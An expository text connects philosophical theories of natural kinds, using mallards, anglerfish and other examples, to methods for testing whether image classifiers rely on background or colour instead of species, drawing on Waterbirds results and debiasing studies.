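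### "If male, then green-headed"

Boyd had seen the difficulty by 1999, before Ereshefsky and Matthen wrote, and suggested that the cluster for a species contains conditional properties, such as "if male and in the first molt, *P*". Mallard drakes and hens would then be similar because they all have the property "if male, then green-headed", even though only the drakes display it.

Ereshefsky and Matthen warn that conditional properties can become a "universal solvent". With enough conditions, even bees and apes share properties. For example, both would grow antennae if they had a bee's genes and environment, and hair if they had an ape's. Boyd's supporters could allow a conditional property only where a single mechanism produces all the forms. This rule would stop bees and apes from being grouped together but keep boys and men together, since each boy grows into a man by one continuous process.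 But according to Ereshefsky and Matthen, it would also separate the males and females of a mammal species, because they differ in their chromosomes and in how they develop.

Magnus reports that Wilson and colleagues defended the conditional properties because biologists' knowledge of a species includes conditional facts. Magnus then considers three readings of the claim that a particular hen would have a green head if she were male.

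It might mean that the hen would have a green head if she were a male mallard. The same is true of the telephone on Magnus's desk, so this can't show that the hen belongs with the drakes.

It might mean that she is a mallard and that a male of her species would have a green head. This is probably also true, but it assumes that she is a mallard, so using it to explain why she is one is circular. Moreover, a fact about other birds makes the statement true.

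Or it might mean that her head would turn green if someone changed her sex. Magnus doesn't know whether it would, and suspects the answer depends on how her sex was changed. An experiment might settle this, but ornithologists counted hens as mallards without needing one.

Some animals do have properties of this type. A female bluehead wrasse, a reef fish, can turn into a male and get a blue head, so the conditional describes something that could happen to her. Similarly, a duckling will become an adult. But for the hen, Magnus's argument against using conditional properties as a definition seems decisive. He adds that they defeat the purpose of a cluster. If even the one-legged mallard has the property "two-legged unless it loses a leg", then every mallard has it, and the account again contains traits that no member can lack.

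Conditional properties are still useful as descriptions. A field guide consists largely of statements such as "male in breeding plumage: green head". Once someone has independently established which birds are mallards, a tester can use those statements to check whether a model expects the right appearance for each sex, age and season.

### Following the mechanism

Magnus thinks HPC theory doesn't require all members of a kind to be similar. He calls the assumption that a kind is mainly a set of similar things "similarity fetishism". In his version, a biologist notices a cluster of properties, finds the mechanism responsible for it, and takes the kind to be whatever falls within the scope of that mechanism. The cluster only helps the biologist find the mechanism. For example, a biologist who starts from the properties of female ducks discovers that they exist because females and males breed,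 and that the same breeding produces males. Both sexes therefore belong to the kind, even if they share very little.

This also answers the complaint that the two sexes develop differently. Magnus agrees that no single process inside both the hen and the drake makes them what they are, but both take part in one larger process, the reproduction and selection of mallards over many generations. A hen can belong to more than one natural kind, so she can also be a member of the narrower kind "female mallard", from which a biologist can infer more about her.

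Seadevils, a group of deep-sea anglerfish, are harder for a theory based on likeness to explain. In *Linophryne arborifera*, the female is a large predator with glowing filaments on her head. The male is tiny, can't feed, and attaches himself to a female. In some seadevils, the two grow together and her blood supplies him. With few exceptions, specialists can't tell from a free-swimming male's features which species of its genus it belongs to. A biologist could infer more from one female about females of other seadevil species than about males of the same species. If projectability were all that mattered, "female anglerfish" would be a better kind than the species.

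Magnus replies that biologists classify in order to explain as well as to infer, and that the species explains why there are any females. He considers the objection that only the female is the real organism and the male is little more than a stage in reproduction. A critic could also cite *Osedax*, a genus of worms that live on the bones of dead whales, whose males are often a hundredth of the female's size and gather in her tube. Magnus answers that biologists recognise these animals as oddities and extend to them a way of classifying developed for ordinary species. This is a reasonable defence of biological practice, but it depends on what most species are like, and Magnus admits that biologists might well classify differently in a world full of seadevils.

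If a male seadevil has no visible features that identify his species, a classifier can't learn to identify it from photographs of his body alone. When he is attached to a female, however, she is excellent evidence of his species, and a model would have good reason to use that context.

### Linking the forms by information

Martínez objects that Magnus's mechanism would count too many animals as members of a species. The breeding that produces hens and drakes also produces mutants, and some mutants found populations that become new species. If everything the mechanism produces belongs to the original species, then so do the animals in these new species.

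Ordinary mutants aren't much of a problem, since a mallard with an odd mutation is still a mallard. New species are a more serious problem. Magnus can reply that his mechanism includes reproductive isolation, so it no longer covers a new population once that population stops breeding with the old one. But then he relies on biologists to determine when that has happened, which he more or less accepts.

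Martínez's own proposal still relies on similarity, but between units larger than a single animal. A cell's nucleus is nothing like its mitochondria, yet cells resemble one another because they have the same parts in the same arrangement. Similarly, a drake differs from a hen, but one pair of mallards is much like another pair. The properties in a cluster don't have to occur in the same animal. One property only has to change the probability of another, perhaps at a different place or time. For example, if there is a female cat here now, there was certainly a male cat somewhere in the fairly recent past.

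Information theory supplies a measure. If *F* has probability P(*F*), and finding *F′* changes this to P(*F* | *F′*), then *F′* carries

log₂ [P(*F* | *F′*) / P(*F*)]

bits of information about *F*. One bit corresponds to a doubling of the probability.

Suppose, in a simplified population, that half the mallards have both a green head and a yellow bill and the other half have neither. Before seeing a bird, an observer gives a yellow bill a probability of ½. Once she sees a green head, the probability is 1, so the head has given her log₂(1 ÷ ½) = 1 bit. A head without green tells her just as much, because it rules out a yellow bill. The average over the whole population is the mutual information between head and bill:

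½ log₂(½ ÷ ¼) + ½ log₂(½ ÷ ¼) = 1 bit

Here ½ is how often each combination occurs, and ¼ is how often it would occur if head and bill were independent. If a tenth of the birds in each half had the other half's bill, the figure would fall to about 0.53 bits.

Mutual information measures how traits vary together, not how alike the animals are. The drakes and hens in this example share neither trait, yet the traits have the highest mutual information that two yes-or-no traits can have. If every bird had a green head and a yellow bill, the birds would match on both traits, but the mutual information would be zero because an observer would learn nothing new about the bill from seeing the head.

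One bit doesn't show that the two halves belong to the same species, though. A collection of half drakes and half crows would also give one bit. Martínez needs a link between the forms themselves. Suppose that mallard hens live on 20% of the ponds in a district, but on 80% of the ponds that have drakes. A drake on a pond then carries log₂(0.8 ÷ 0.2) = 2 bits about the presence of a hen, and this link exists because the two breed together.

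Mallards also carry information about their parasites, which are not mallards. Martínez answers that a cluster is a species only if common descent is part of what maintains the links. That excludes most parasites and partners, but perhaps not aphids and the bacterium *Buchnera*, whose lineages have descended together for millions of years. For such cases he suggests also requiring that each organism have a single genome. These additions are sensible, but descent still determines which organisms belong to a species, much as Ereshefsky and Matthen thought. A tester can still use the information to check how the forms of a species fit together.

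Martínez uses the same mathematics to measure cues. "Has wings" raises the probability of a beak, feathers and eggs much more than "has eyes" does, so it is the more "criterial" property of birds. But a property that is "criterial" in this sense may be only a cue.

### Stable clusters without a mechanism

Another way to avoid arguments about the mechanism is to leave it out. *Natural Kindness* (Slater 2014) argues that a kind is useful for inference because its cluster of properties is stable, whatever the cause. A mechanism doesn't guarantee stability. A thermostat is a homeostatic mechanism, but a badly wired one won't keep a room warm. Stability doesn't always require a mechanism either. No known process holds an up quark's charge and spin together, and some traits may persist in a group of species only because nothing has disturbed them. Disruptive selection may also be pulling a species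 apart so slowly that a conservation ecologist can ignore it.

Slater requires a kind of stability he calls "cliquish". If five friends usually go about together and you see three of them at the mall, the other two are probably there. Likewise, in a cluster of properties *P*, *Q*, *R*, *S* and *T*, many of the smaller combinations, such as *P*, *Q* and *R*, must make the rest probable. This must remain true under the changes that matter to the people using the category. An ecologist needs a cluster that would survive a rise in the number of predators, but not necessarily one that would exist if the species had evolved differently millions of years ago. A category can therefore be a natural kind for one field and not for another.

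Onishi and Serpico (2021), in *Homeostatic Property Cluster Theory without Homeostatic Mechanisms*, think that Slater has removed too much. In 2013 biologists reported that a young planthopper, a kind of insect, synchronises its jump with tiny gears on its hind legs. It was reasonable to expect the same gears in other young planthoppers, because something so intricate must have a cause that the others share. A stable cluster of known properties gives no reason to expect that the others share a newly discovered one. A defender of Slater could reply that new anatomical discoveries usually extend to the rest of an insect species, and that this pattern is stable too. Onishi and Serpico answer that the pattern wouldn't settle whether the gears belong to the familiar kind or mark a new one.

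Their other objection is that an organism has very different properties at different stages of its life, and Slater's account doesn't explain what makes these stages of one kind. The same problem arises with the sexes in mallards. A green head, a white neck ring and a curled tail predict a yellow bill, so drakes in breeding plumage form an excellent stable cluster. Hens form another. Slater would probably have to connect the two clusters by mentioning breeding or growth, the processes he wanted to leave out.

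### Choosing the mechanism

If the theory has to include a mechanism after all, someone must specify which one. The philosopher Carl Craver argued in 2009 that human interests partly determine the answer, and Onishi and Serpico distinguish three difficulties in his argument. It may be unclear which factors are parts of a mechanism and which are only its surroundings. Whether two mechanisms count as the same may depend on how detailed the description is. And causes don't always match clusters one to one. People acquire HIV in several ways and develop the same illness, whereas late syphilis can take several forms. Onishi and Serpico find the same difficulties in a more recent account by Muhammad Ali Khalidi, who replaces mechanisms with networks of causes.

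Which animals count as mallards can depend on which mechanism we choose. If the mechanism is whatever makes a drake's plumage develop, it covers only drakes. If it is interbreeding, it also covers hens and ducklings, the white Pekin, and perhaps some black ducks. If it includes natural selection in the wild, it may exclude the Pekin. All of these processes are real, and a biologist could have a good reason to study any of them.

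Onishi and Serpico don't conclude that the choice is arbitrary. A person chooses the purpose, but which grouping serves it depends on facts about the world. For example, a wildlife manager who wants to know which birds could breed together next spring can get the answer wrong. The specification should therefore state the purpose as well as whose usage it follows.

### From theory to test

Of these theories, only the bare list of traits requires all mallards to look alike. A concept may therefore be right even if it covers dissimilar forms. Suppose a model's activations place drakes and hens in separate regions, but the model calls both mallards. This separation isn't evidence of a mistake, because drakes and hens look different. If another model has a single compact region for "mallard", full of green-headed birds on ponds, it may have learned only the drakes.

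Scattered activations aren't evidence that a model has learned a species, because a flexible model can put any two groups under one label, just as enough conditional properties can unite bees and apes. For mallards, the tester has to check that the model includes the dissimilar members and excludes similar non-members, such as mottled ducks.

For the hardest cases, the correct labels should come from DNA or from records of which birds bred together. When two species look the same, as the fruit flies nearly do, failing to tell them apart in photographs doesn't count against the model.

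| Theory | What unites the members | What a tester should check |
|---|---|---|
| List of traits | Traits that all members and no other animals have | Whether the model accepts mallards that lack a listed trait and rejects other ducks that have it |
| Boyd's HPC | Properties that tend to occur together, and the mechanisms that keep them together | Whether the model still recognises a mallard when one typical trait is missing and the others are present |
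| HPC with conditional properties | The same set of "if male, then …" properties in every member | Whether the model expects the right appearance for each sex, age and season |
| Population structure theory | Descent within one lineage of populations, whatever forms it contains | Whether the model includes every stable form and excludes look-alikes, with labels based on breeding or DNA |
| Magnus's version of HPC | One process of reproduction and selection that produces all the forms | Whether the model gives parents and their offspring the same species, even when they look different |
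| Martínez's informational clusters | Forms that make one another more probable, partly through common descent | Whether one form leads the model to expect the others, without counting parasites or neighbours as members |
| Slater's stable clusters | Properties that reliably predict one another under the changes that matter to the users | Whether the model's inferences hold on new ponds, in new seasons and in other conditions of use |
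| Mechanisms chosen by interest (Craver; Onishi and Serpico) | A real causal process that suits a stated purpose | Whether the specification states the purpose, and whether the verdict changes when the Pekin counts as a mallard |

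## Testing whether background or colour stands in for species

Background and colour are convenient alternative explanations to test first, because either can change while the species stays the same. A mallard is still a mallard if it is albino or standing on a city street. Ordinary collections contain few photographs of such birds, so a tester has to find or create these images.

### Crossing the species with the background

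The tester first defines the surface property that might stand in for species, such as "open water behind the bird", precisely enough that two people would sort the photographs the same way. Combining this property with species gives four cells: mallards on water, mallards away from water, other ducks on water, and other ducks away from water. The tester fills all four with photographs, even those that are rare in nature, and reports the accuracy in each cell instead of the average. The test includes other ducks because a model that answered "mallard" to every photograph would get every mallard right.

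Researchers have often used this crossed design with Waterbirds, a set of composite pictures. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, cut birds out of photographs of 200 species and pasted them onto scenes of oceans and lakes, or of bamboo and broadleaf forest. Seabirds and swimming birds, including the mallard, count as "waterbirds" and all others as "landbirds". In the training set about 95% of the birds have the background that suits them. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning* (2023) gives the counts:

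| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

Suppose a model ignores the bird and answers "waterbird" whenever it finds water. It is right on 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 pictures, or 95.0%. It is also wrong on every picture in the two small cells. If *w* is the share of pictures in a cell and *a* the accuracy there, the overall accuracy is

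*w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + *w*₃*a*₃ + *w*₄*a*₄ = 0.730 × 1 + 0.038 × 0 + 0.012 × 0 + 0.220 × 1 = 0.950

Waterbirds on land make up only 1.2% of the set, so a model could misclassify all of them and lose just 1.2 points of overall accuracy. Researchers therefore also report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of bird type and background where the model does worst. A model that classifies by background alone has a worst-group accuracy of 0%.

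Sagawa and colleagues split each type of bird in their test set equally between land and water backgrounds, to measure performance on the rare cells properly. They then fine-tuned a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier already trained on ImageNet, on Waterbirds in the ordinary way, with three settings. The averages below weight the cells by their share of the training set.

| Setting | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
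|---|---|---|
| Standard, 300 passes through the data | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 95.7% | 21.3% |
| Stopped after one pass | 93.8% | 6.7% |

The averages differ by 3.5 points and the worst cells by more than 50. Someone who saw only the averages might have released any of the three models. Testing on the training pictures would not have revealed the first model's weakness either, because it classified all of them correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land. It had apparently memorised those 56 without learning enough from them to recognise other waterbirds in a forest.

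### How many separating cases are enough

Suppose a model correctly identifies 60 mallards on city streets and makes no errors. If its true error rate on such photographs is *p*, the chance of no errors in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At an error rate of 5%, that chance is 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046, a little under one in twenty. So the tester can rule out error rates above about 5% with 95% confidence, but the model may still get one street mallard in 25 wrong. The highest error rate that a clean run leaves open is

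*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n* when *n* is large.

| Separating cases, all correct | Error rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

A few errors considerably widen the range of plausible error rates. With three errors in 60, the observed rate is 5%, but the true rate could be as high as 12%.

These numbers apply to each cell separately. If street mallards were as rare as waterbirds on land are in the Waterbirds training set, a tester would have to draw more than 5,000 photographs at random to find 60. Searching for street mallards directly would take much less work.

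The formula also assumes that the cases are independent and the labels correct. Sixty frames of one tame duck on one afternoon are closer to a single case than to 60. At the 12.3% label error rate that Luccioni and Rolnick found, the chance that 60 pictures all have correct labels is less than one in a thousand, so even a perfect model would almost certainly appear to make mistakes. Bird labels are more reliable than those for most animals. In 65% of the bird classes, fewer than 5% of labels were wrong, while in 40% of the reptile classes, more than 25% were. But labels were wrong more often in classes meant for a single species (15.5%) than in broader ones (9.2%), and an audit of "mallard" needs single-species classes. Someone who knows ducks should therefore check every separating case by hand, which is feasible for a few hundred pictures.

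Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of several estimates, so it tends to understate the model's true accuracy on that group. If a tester has 20 small groups, one will probably look bad by chance, so the tester needs a second sample from the worst group before drawing a conclusion.

### Cows, huskies, tench and hummingbirds

A handful of animal examples made the problem famous, although they differ a good deal in what they establish.

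Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, showed a commercial image-labelling service three photographs of cows. For a cow in an Alpine pasture, the service returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For one on a beach, its top five labels included "water" and "seashore" but no animal, and for another by the sea, its closest label was "mammal". Three photographs are only an illustration, but the paper also reports an experiment. The researchers trained a network on 13,553 pictures from ten motion-triggered wildlife cameras in the American Southwest, then tested it on pictures taken at the same sites on other days and on pictures from nine new sites in the region. The error rate was 19.06% at the familiar sites and 41.04% at the new ones.

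The background may not explain the whole difference. Cropping each picture to a box around the animal lowered the error rates to 8.14% at familiar sites and 19.56% at new ones. This halved the gap, from 22 points to 11, but the error rate was still more than twice as high at new sites. The boxes included some background, and the cameras also differed in position and lighting, with some using infrared and others a white flash. Moving to a new site changes all of these at once, whereas a crossed design changes only the background.

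The husky classifier is the most widely repeated example, but it is the weakest evidence that networks learn such shortcuts from ordinary collections of pictures, because its makers built it to be bad. In 2016 Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin trained it on 20 pictures, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, to test whether people would notice. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its answers, two of which were wrong. Ten students trusted the classifier at first, but only three did after they had also seen which parts of each picture the answers depended on. The experiment shows that people can miss a shortcut and that a good explanation can reveal it.

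One example from ordinary training on ImageNet is the tench, a freshwater fish. In 2019 Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge built a network that scores small patches of a picture separately and adds up the scores, so we can see which patches supported the answer. For the tench, these often showed an angler's fingers against a greenish background. This is direct evidence that their network relied on such patches, but it doesn't show that networks able to combine distant parts of a picture into a whole fish do the same. To show that a network used the fingers instead of the fish, a tester would also need pictures of tench without hands and of hands holding other fish.

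Neuhaus and colleagues (2023) ran a test that most testers skip. They collected photographs of bird feeders with no hummingbird in them, and ImageNet classifiers often labelled them "hummingbird". This is weaker evidence of a flaw than it seems, because ImageNet has no class for feeders, and a classifier that must choose one of its 1,000 classes might reasonably choose the bird that visits them. A fairer test would allow the model to answer "none of these".

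Later models have done better on some of these tests, though not uniformly. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning* reports how two versions of CLIP, a 2021 model from OpenAI that matches pictures with captions, did on Waterbirds before any training on it. The accuracies are easier to interpret as the share of pictures in each cell that the model called "waterbird":

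| Cell | CLIP, ResNet-50 version | CLIP, large transformer version |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 6.6% | 0.7% |
| Landbird on water | 55.1% | 9.8% |
| Waterbird on land | 59.0% | 34.0% |
| Waterbird on water | 91.6% | 55.6% |

In the ResNet version, background matters almost as much as the bird. Replacing land with water raises the rate of "waterbird" answers by 49 points for landbirds and 33 for waterbirds, while replacing a landbird with a waterbird raises it by 52 points on land and 37 on water. In the transformer, the background adds only 9 and 22 points, and the bird adds 33 and 46. Yet the transformer has lower worst-group accuracy, 34.0% against 44.9% for the ResNet. Its main fault is that it rarely answers "waterbird", and it misses 44% of waterbirds even on water. Comparing only the worst groups would suggest that the transformer depends more on background, but the four groups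 together suggest that it depends less.

The same paper found that CLIP had no particular trouble with blond men. Many smaller hair-colour classifiers fail on this group because most blond people in their training pictures are women. So a shortcut that misleads one model may not mislead another. The multimodal models of late 2026 are far larger than CLIP, and their training pictures probably include plenty of cows on beaches. Neither good nor bad scores from older models reliably predict how these models will do, so an auditor has to fill the four cells again for the model being tested.

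### What pasted backgrounds leave out

Cutting and pasting gives a tester as many rare combinations as needed, but it also produces odd pictures. The bird may have hard edges, the wrong lighting or no reflection. A test called the Background Challenge includes a control for this. *MaskTune* (2022) gives its results for an ordinary ResNet-50 on pictures from nine broad classes:

| Picture | Accuracy |
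|---|---|
| Original | 96.3% |
| Object pasted onto a background from another picture of its own class | 89.8% |
| Object pasted onto a random background | 75.6% |
| Object with no background | 85.6% |

Pasting the object onto a new background lowered the classifier's score by 6.5 points even when the background suited the object. A random background lowered it by another 14.2. A tester who compared only the originals with the random backgrounds would wrongly attribute the whole 20.7-point drop to misleading backgrounds. The classifier also did better with no background than with a random one, so random backgrounds lowered its score by adding wrong cues as well as by removing the right ones.

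Waterbirds avoids part of this problem because every bird in it is a cut-out, including those on suitable backgrounds. But a cut-out can still show evidence of its original surroundings. For example, a duck photographed while swimming still has no visible legs when pasted into a bamboo forest, and a model could classify it correctly by its flat lower edge.

*MaskTune* describes two further faults. Some of the background scenes already had birds in them, so a picture labelled "landbird" might also show a waterbird. Some landbirds were also mislabelled because of their names. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) counts three mislabelled species. A class list in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) still has the eastern towhee, western meadowlark and western wood pewee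 under "water", along with the mallard. The mislabelling probably happened because terns are on Sagawa and colleagues' list of seabirds, and the letters "tern" occur in "eastern" and "western".

A model that recognises a meadowlark in a forest as a landbird therefore loses a point in the cell that decides its worst-group accuracy. *MaskTune* corrected the labels, removed pictures with extra birds, and trained an ordinary ResNet-50 that scored 80.8% in its worst cell, compared with the 60.0% that Sagawa and colleagues had published. The training may have differed in other ways, so the corrections may not explain the whole gap. Still, anyone who quotes a Waterbirds score should say which version of the pictures it comes from.

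The mix of species inside a cell also matters, so a good score for "waterbirds on land" may depend on which waterbirds the tester chose. When the 2025 paper on hierarchical ambiguity sets changed which species made up the rarest group, most of the training methods it compared did notably worse in their worst cell.

A more basic limit for anyone auditing "mallard" is that "waterbird" isn't a species or a lineage. The label groups albatrosses, pelicans and mallards, so a model could pass by detecting long bills and webbed feet without being able to recognise any one species. The Waterbirds dataset can show that a model relies on scenery, but testing whether scenery stands in for the mallard requires comparing mallards with other ducks.

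Unedited photographs of mallards in car parks and gardens avoid the faults of pasting, but they have other biases, since the birds are probably tamer, closer to the camera and standing up. It makes sense to use both types of picture. If a model fails on mallards pasted into street scenes but not on mallards photographed there, the editing is a more likely cause than the background.

### Habitat as evidence

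This test may be unfair to a model that uses habitat as a cue, since mallards do live on water and a birdwatcher who ignored habitat would identify fewer birds correctly. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning* makes a related point about its own method, which looks for objects whose absence lowers a model's accuracy. In one example, a classifier recognised 55% of the training pictures of Rhodesian ridgebacks, a breed of dog, but only 24% when the dog had no collar. A classifier might also do worse on taxis that aren't yellow. Yellow paint is a sensible cue for a taxi and a collar is irrelevant to the breed, but the drop in accuracy looks the same in both cases, so someone who knows the subject has to decide which cues are reasonable.

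The naturalist's objection is partly right, and the Waterbirds counts show how far it goes. Suppose an ideal observer knows the training frequencies and weighs all the evidence correctly. Let *k* be the number of times more likely the bird's appearance is if it is a waterbird than if it is a landbird. On a land background, the odds that it is a waterbird are

(56 ÷ 3,498) × *k*

On a land background, the observer should answer "waterbird" only if the bird's appearance favours a waterbird by more than 62 to 1. On a water background, it should answer "landbird" only if the appearance favours a landbird by more than 5.7 to 1. A blurred or distant bird often won't provide evidence that strong, so the observer will make most of its mistakes in the two small groups, waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. A model that had learned the wrong concept would do the same, so low worst-group accuracy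 is not enough to show that a model has substituted background for species.

Varying how clearly the bird is visible can help show whether the model uses the background as a cue or has confused it with the species. If the background is only a cue, its influence should shrink as the view of the bird improves, because a clear view of a mallard's bill, wing patch and tail should outweigh any forest background. If the model has confused the two, the influence will stay large however good the view is. The tester can blur the bird by different amounts, keep the background sharp, and measure how the gap between cells changes. The main test works best with photographs in which an ornithologist could identify the bird with the background covered, because an ideal observer wouldn't need the background to identify those birds.

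The objection also assumes that the background is as informative where people use the model as it was in training. It need not be for Waterbirds, where Sagawa and colleagues chose the 95% figure themselves. Real associations between birds and habitats are usually looser, and they vary with season and drought. Even a reliable habitat cue, though fine in a phone app for park visitors, is a problem for an ecologist surveying where mallards live. If the model under-reports mallards away from water, the survey results will partly reflect the model's habitat assumption.

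### Whether training can remove a shortcut

If ordinary training tends to produce models that lean on the background, changing the training may produce different ones from the same pictures.

Sagawa and colleagues trained their networks to reduce the error in the worst cell instead of the average error. This raised worst-group accuracy from 6.7% to 86.0% when they stopped training early, and from 60.0% to 76.9% with standard settings. Their method needs group labels, which record each training picture's cell, so someone must already have identified the rival property. Much of the later work tries to do without these labels.

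*MaskTune* hides the parts of each picture that most influenced a trained model's prediction, then trains the model a little longer so that it has to use other evidence. In *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations*, Sadiku, Chitranshi and colleagues (2025) edited each picture slightly, in a way meant to look realistic, until a classifier changed its prediction. They then trained a new classifier on the edited pictures, using those wrong predictions as labels. When tested on the original pictures, the new classifier relied less on background than one trained normally.

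Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, changed the task itself. An ordinary classifier estimates P(label | picture) directly. Once the background has given it confident, correct answers for most of the training pictures, there is little error left to push it towards studying the bird. A generative classifier instead learns what pictures with each label look like, and then chooses the label with the highest value of

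P(picture | label) × P(label)

A generative classifier has to model the whole picture, so it has to learn about the bird as well as the scenery. Li and colleagues built one from a diffusion model, the type of network that generates images by removing noise. The classifier tries to remove noise from the picture under each label in turn, then picks the label that gives the smallest error. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 79.4%, against 32.2% for ordinary training, and average accuracy rose from 88.8% to 96.8%. The remaining 17-point gap between average and worst-group accuracy suggests that the classifier still uses the background to some extent. Generative classifiers also had the best score on the hardest cases in four other benchmarks, covering faces, tissue slides, satellite images and online comments, though average accuracy on the comments fell from 90.6% to 79.8%.

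| Study | Network | Worst cell, ordinary training | Worst cell, changed training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues | ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet, best of three settings | 60.0% | 86.0% |
| *MaskTune* | ResNet-50, corrected pictures | 80.8% | 86.4% |
| Sadiku and colleagues | ResNet-50 with earlier training | 65.0% | 76.1% |
| Li and colleagues | Networks with no earlier training | 32.2% | 79.4% |

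The figures in the fourth column can't be compared directly across studies, because the scores for ordinary training in the third column range from 32.2% to 80.8%, depending on the network's earlier training and the version of the pictures. Li and colleagues achieved by far the largest improvement, but they started from the lowest score. Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026) reached the highest recent figure, 89.5% without group labels, in *SAGE*. They sorted the pictures in each class into clusters of similar ones and had an image generator produce more examples of the rare clusters.

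These results don't show how well a company's repair will work when rare cases are really scarce. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested five methods under harsher conditions, using nine versions of five image datasets. In eight of these versions, the smallest group had only eight pictures for training and two for validation, which developers use to choose between models. If a model gets both validation pictures right, its true error rate could still be as high as 78%, as the table of sample sizes shows. Consistent with this, Delzer and Bender found that choosing a model by its validation score was unreliable.

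The most successful method had the best average across groups in six of the nine versions. It shows a teacher slightly altered pictures that changed the model's answer, and the teacher says whether the category really changed. In one dataset, the model was supposed to recognise smiles but relied on a watermark that the researchers had added. The method raised the model's average across groups from 51.3% to 79.6%, and its result for the worst group from 7.3% to 51.2%. On one version of a cancer dataset, however, it left the average unchanged and lowered the result for the worst group. The teacher in these tests was a second network trained on balanced data, which stood in for a human expert. A company using the method would need either an expert with the patience to judge the pictures or balanced data, and the lack of balanced data is what caused the problem in the first place.

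Four of the methods needed group labels, and Delzer and Bender tried to produce these automatically. They mapped the pixels that influenced each answer and grouped similar maps, hoping that answers based on the proxy would form their own clusters. In four of the nine versions, the results were too poor to use. One difficult proxy was a person's sex, which affects many parts of a face at once. By analogy, an automatic search may find ponds more easily than male plumage.

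Truong and Truong (2026), in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, studied when networks stop relying on a shortcut on their own. They assigned a colour to each of ten classes of small images, put a coloured border around each image, and varied how often the border matched the class. They then tested the networks on images without borders.

| How often the border matched the class in training | Accuracy without borders |
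|---|---|
| 50% | 78.2% |
| 80% | 74.8% |
| 95% | 58.5% |
| 100% | 10.2% |

With ten classes, guessing would give 10% accuracy. When the border always matched the class, the network could label every training picture correctly from the border alone. Including even 5% of pictures where the border didn't match made a large difference, which suggests that adding a few hundred brown-headed or land-based mallards to a training set could help.

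Truong and Truong's explanation is less convincing. They argue that networks first reach a shortcut that needs large weights, and that weight decay, a routine pressure towards smaller weights, slowly moves them to a better solution. But the paper contradicts itself about which solution has the larger weights, and the predicted relation between weight decay and delay didn't appear in the border experiment. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy stayed between 7% and 9% whatever the weight decay. That result comes from a small six-layer network with no earlier training, so it is weak evidence about larger networks.

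A repaired model also needs to be tested again. Adding forest scenes to its training data may stop it from relying on water but leave it just as dependent on green heads, or on another correlated property that nobody has listed.

### Colour

Colour is harder to test than background because it belongs to the animal. A tester can replace a pond without changing the duck, but recolouring the duck changes some of the evidence a good birdwatcher would use to identify the species.

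The simplest test is to convert the photographs to greyscale. If a model still recognises mallards, it doesn't need the green of the drake's head. But greyscale keeps the pattern of light and dark, and a drake's dark head above a white neck ring remains conspicuous, so the model may still be recognising only drakes. If accuracy falls, it may be because the model was trained on few greyscale photographs. To check this, the tester can also convert pictures of other birds, including species in which colour matters little. The fall points to the green head only if it is larger for mallards than for these other birds.

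Recolouring the drake's head brown is more specific, and the tester should also do the reverse by giving another kind of duck a green head. Crossing species with head colour gives another four cells. Suppose a model accepts 58 of 60 untouched drakes, 41 of the same drakes with brown heads, and 2 of 60 other ducks with green heads. The model clearly relies on head colour, since it accepted 17 fewer drakes after the edit, but it doesn't generally classify green-headed ducks as mallards. If it accepted only 5 of the brown-headed drakes and 50 of the other ducks with green heads, that would be strong evidence that it does.

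Because the same bird appears before and after the edit, the tester can compare the model's "mallard" score picture by picture, which is more sensitive than comparing two groups of birds. As a control, the tester makes a second edit of about the same size, such as recolouring a patch of water. If the control lowers the score as much as the brown head does, the model is probably reacting to traces of the editing.

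Even a perfect edit can remove legitimate evidence of a bird's species. American black ducks resemble dark mallard hens, but the clear white borders on a mallard's blue wing patch help tell them apart. If someone darkens a photograph of a mallard hen and paints out those borders, the result looks like an American black duck, and "mallard" is no longer the best description of the picture. A model that changes its answer has used colour as an ornithologist would.

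For this reason, ornithologists should label the edited pictures without seeing the originals. If they still identify the bird confidently from its bill, shape and tail, the model should too. If they hesitate, it is reasonable for the model to be somewhat less confident, and the tester can compare its drop in confidence with theirs. If they name another species, the picture can't serve as a separating case for "mallard".

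Albino and melanistic animals let a tester vary colour without changing the species or editing the photograph. Albino animals lack melanin, the pigment responsible for blacks and browns, and melanistic animals have unusually large amounts of it. A black panther, for example, is a melanistic leopard or jaguar, often with its spots still faintly visible. But such animals are rare, and people probably photograph many of them in zoos, so the background may change as well. White mallards are also hard to interpret because most white ducks on a village pond are farm ducks, which the survey's specification excludes. A model that rejects a wild albino may therefore be applying a reasonable rule that happens to be wrong for that bird. A tester should record how the model does on such birds but give the result little weight unless other evidence agrees.

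Look-alike species test the opposite error, in which a model accepts the wrong bird because it has the right colours. The shoveler is the obvious choice for green heads. For other species, testers can start from human mistakes. *CrypticBio* (2025) is a large dataset of species that people often confuse, such as birds mistaken for house sparrows and beetles mistaken for harlequin ladybirds. A network may also confuse species that no birdwatcher would. To find these, the tester can run the model on photographs of every duck in the region, note which species it most often calls "mallard", and then use new photographs of those species to check whether the confusion is real.

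## Testing across sexes, ages and other forms of one species

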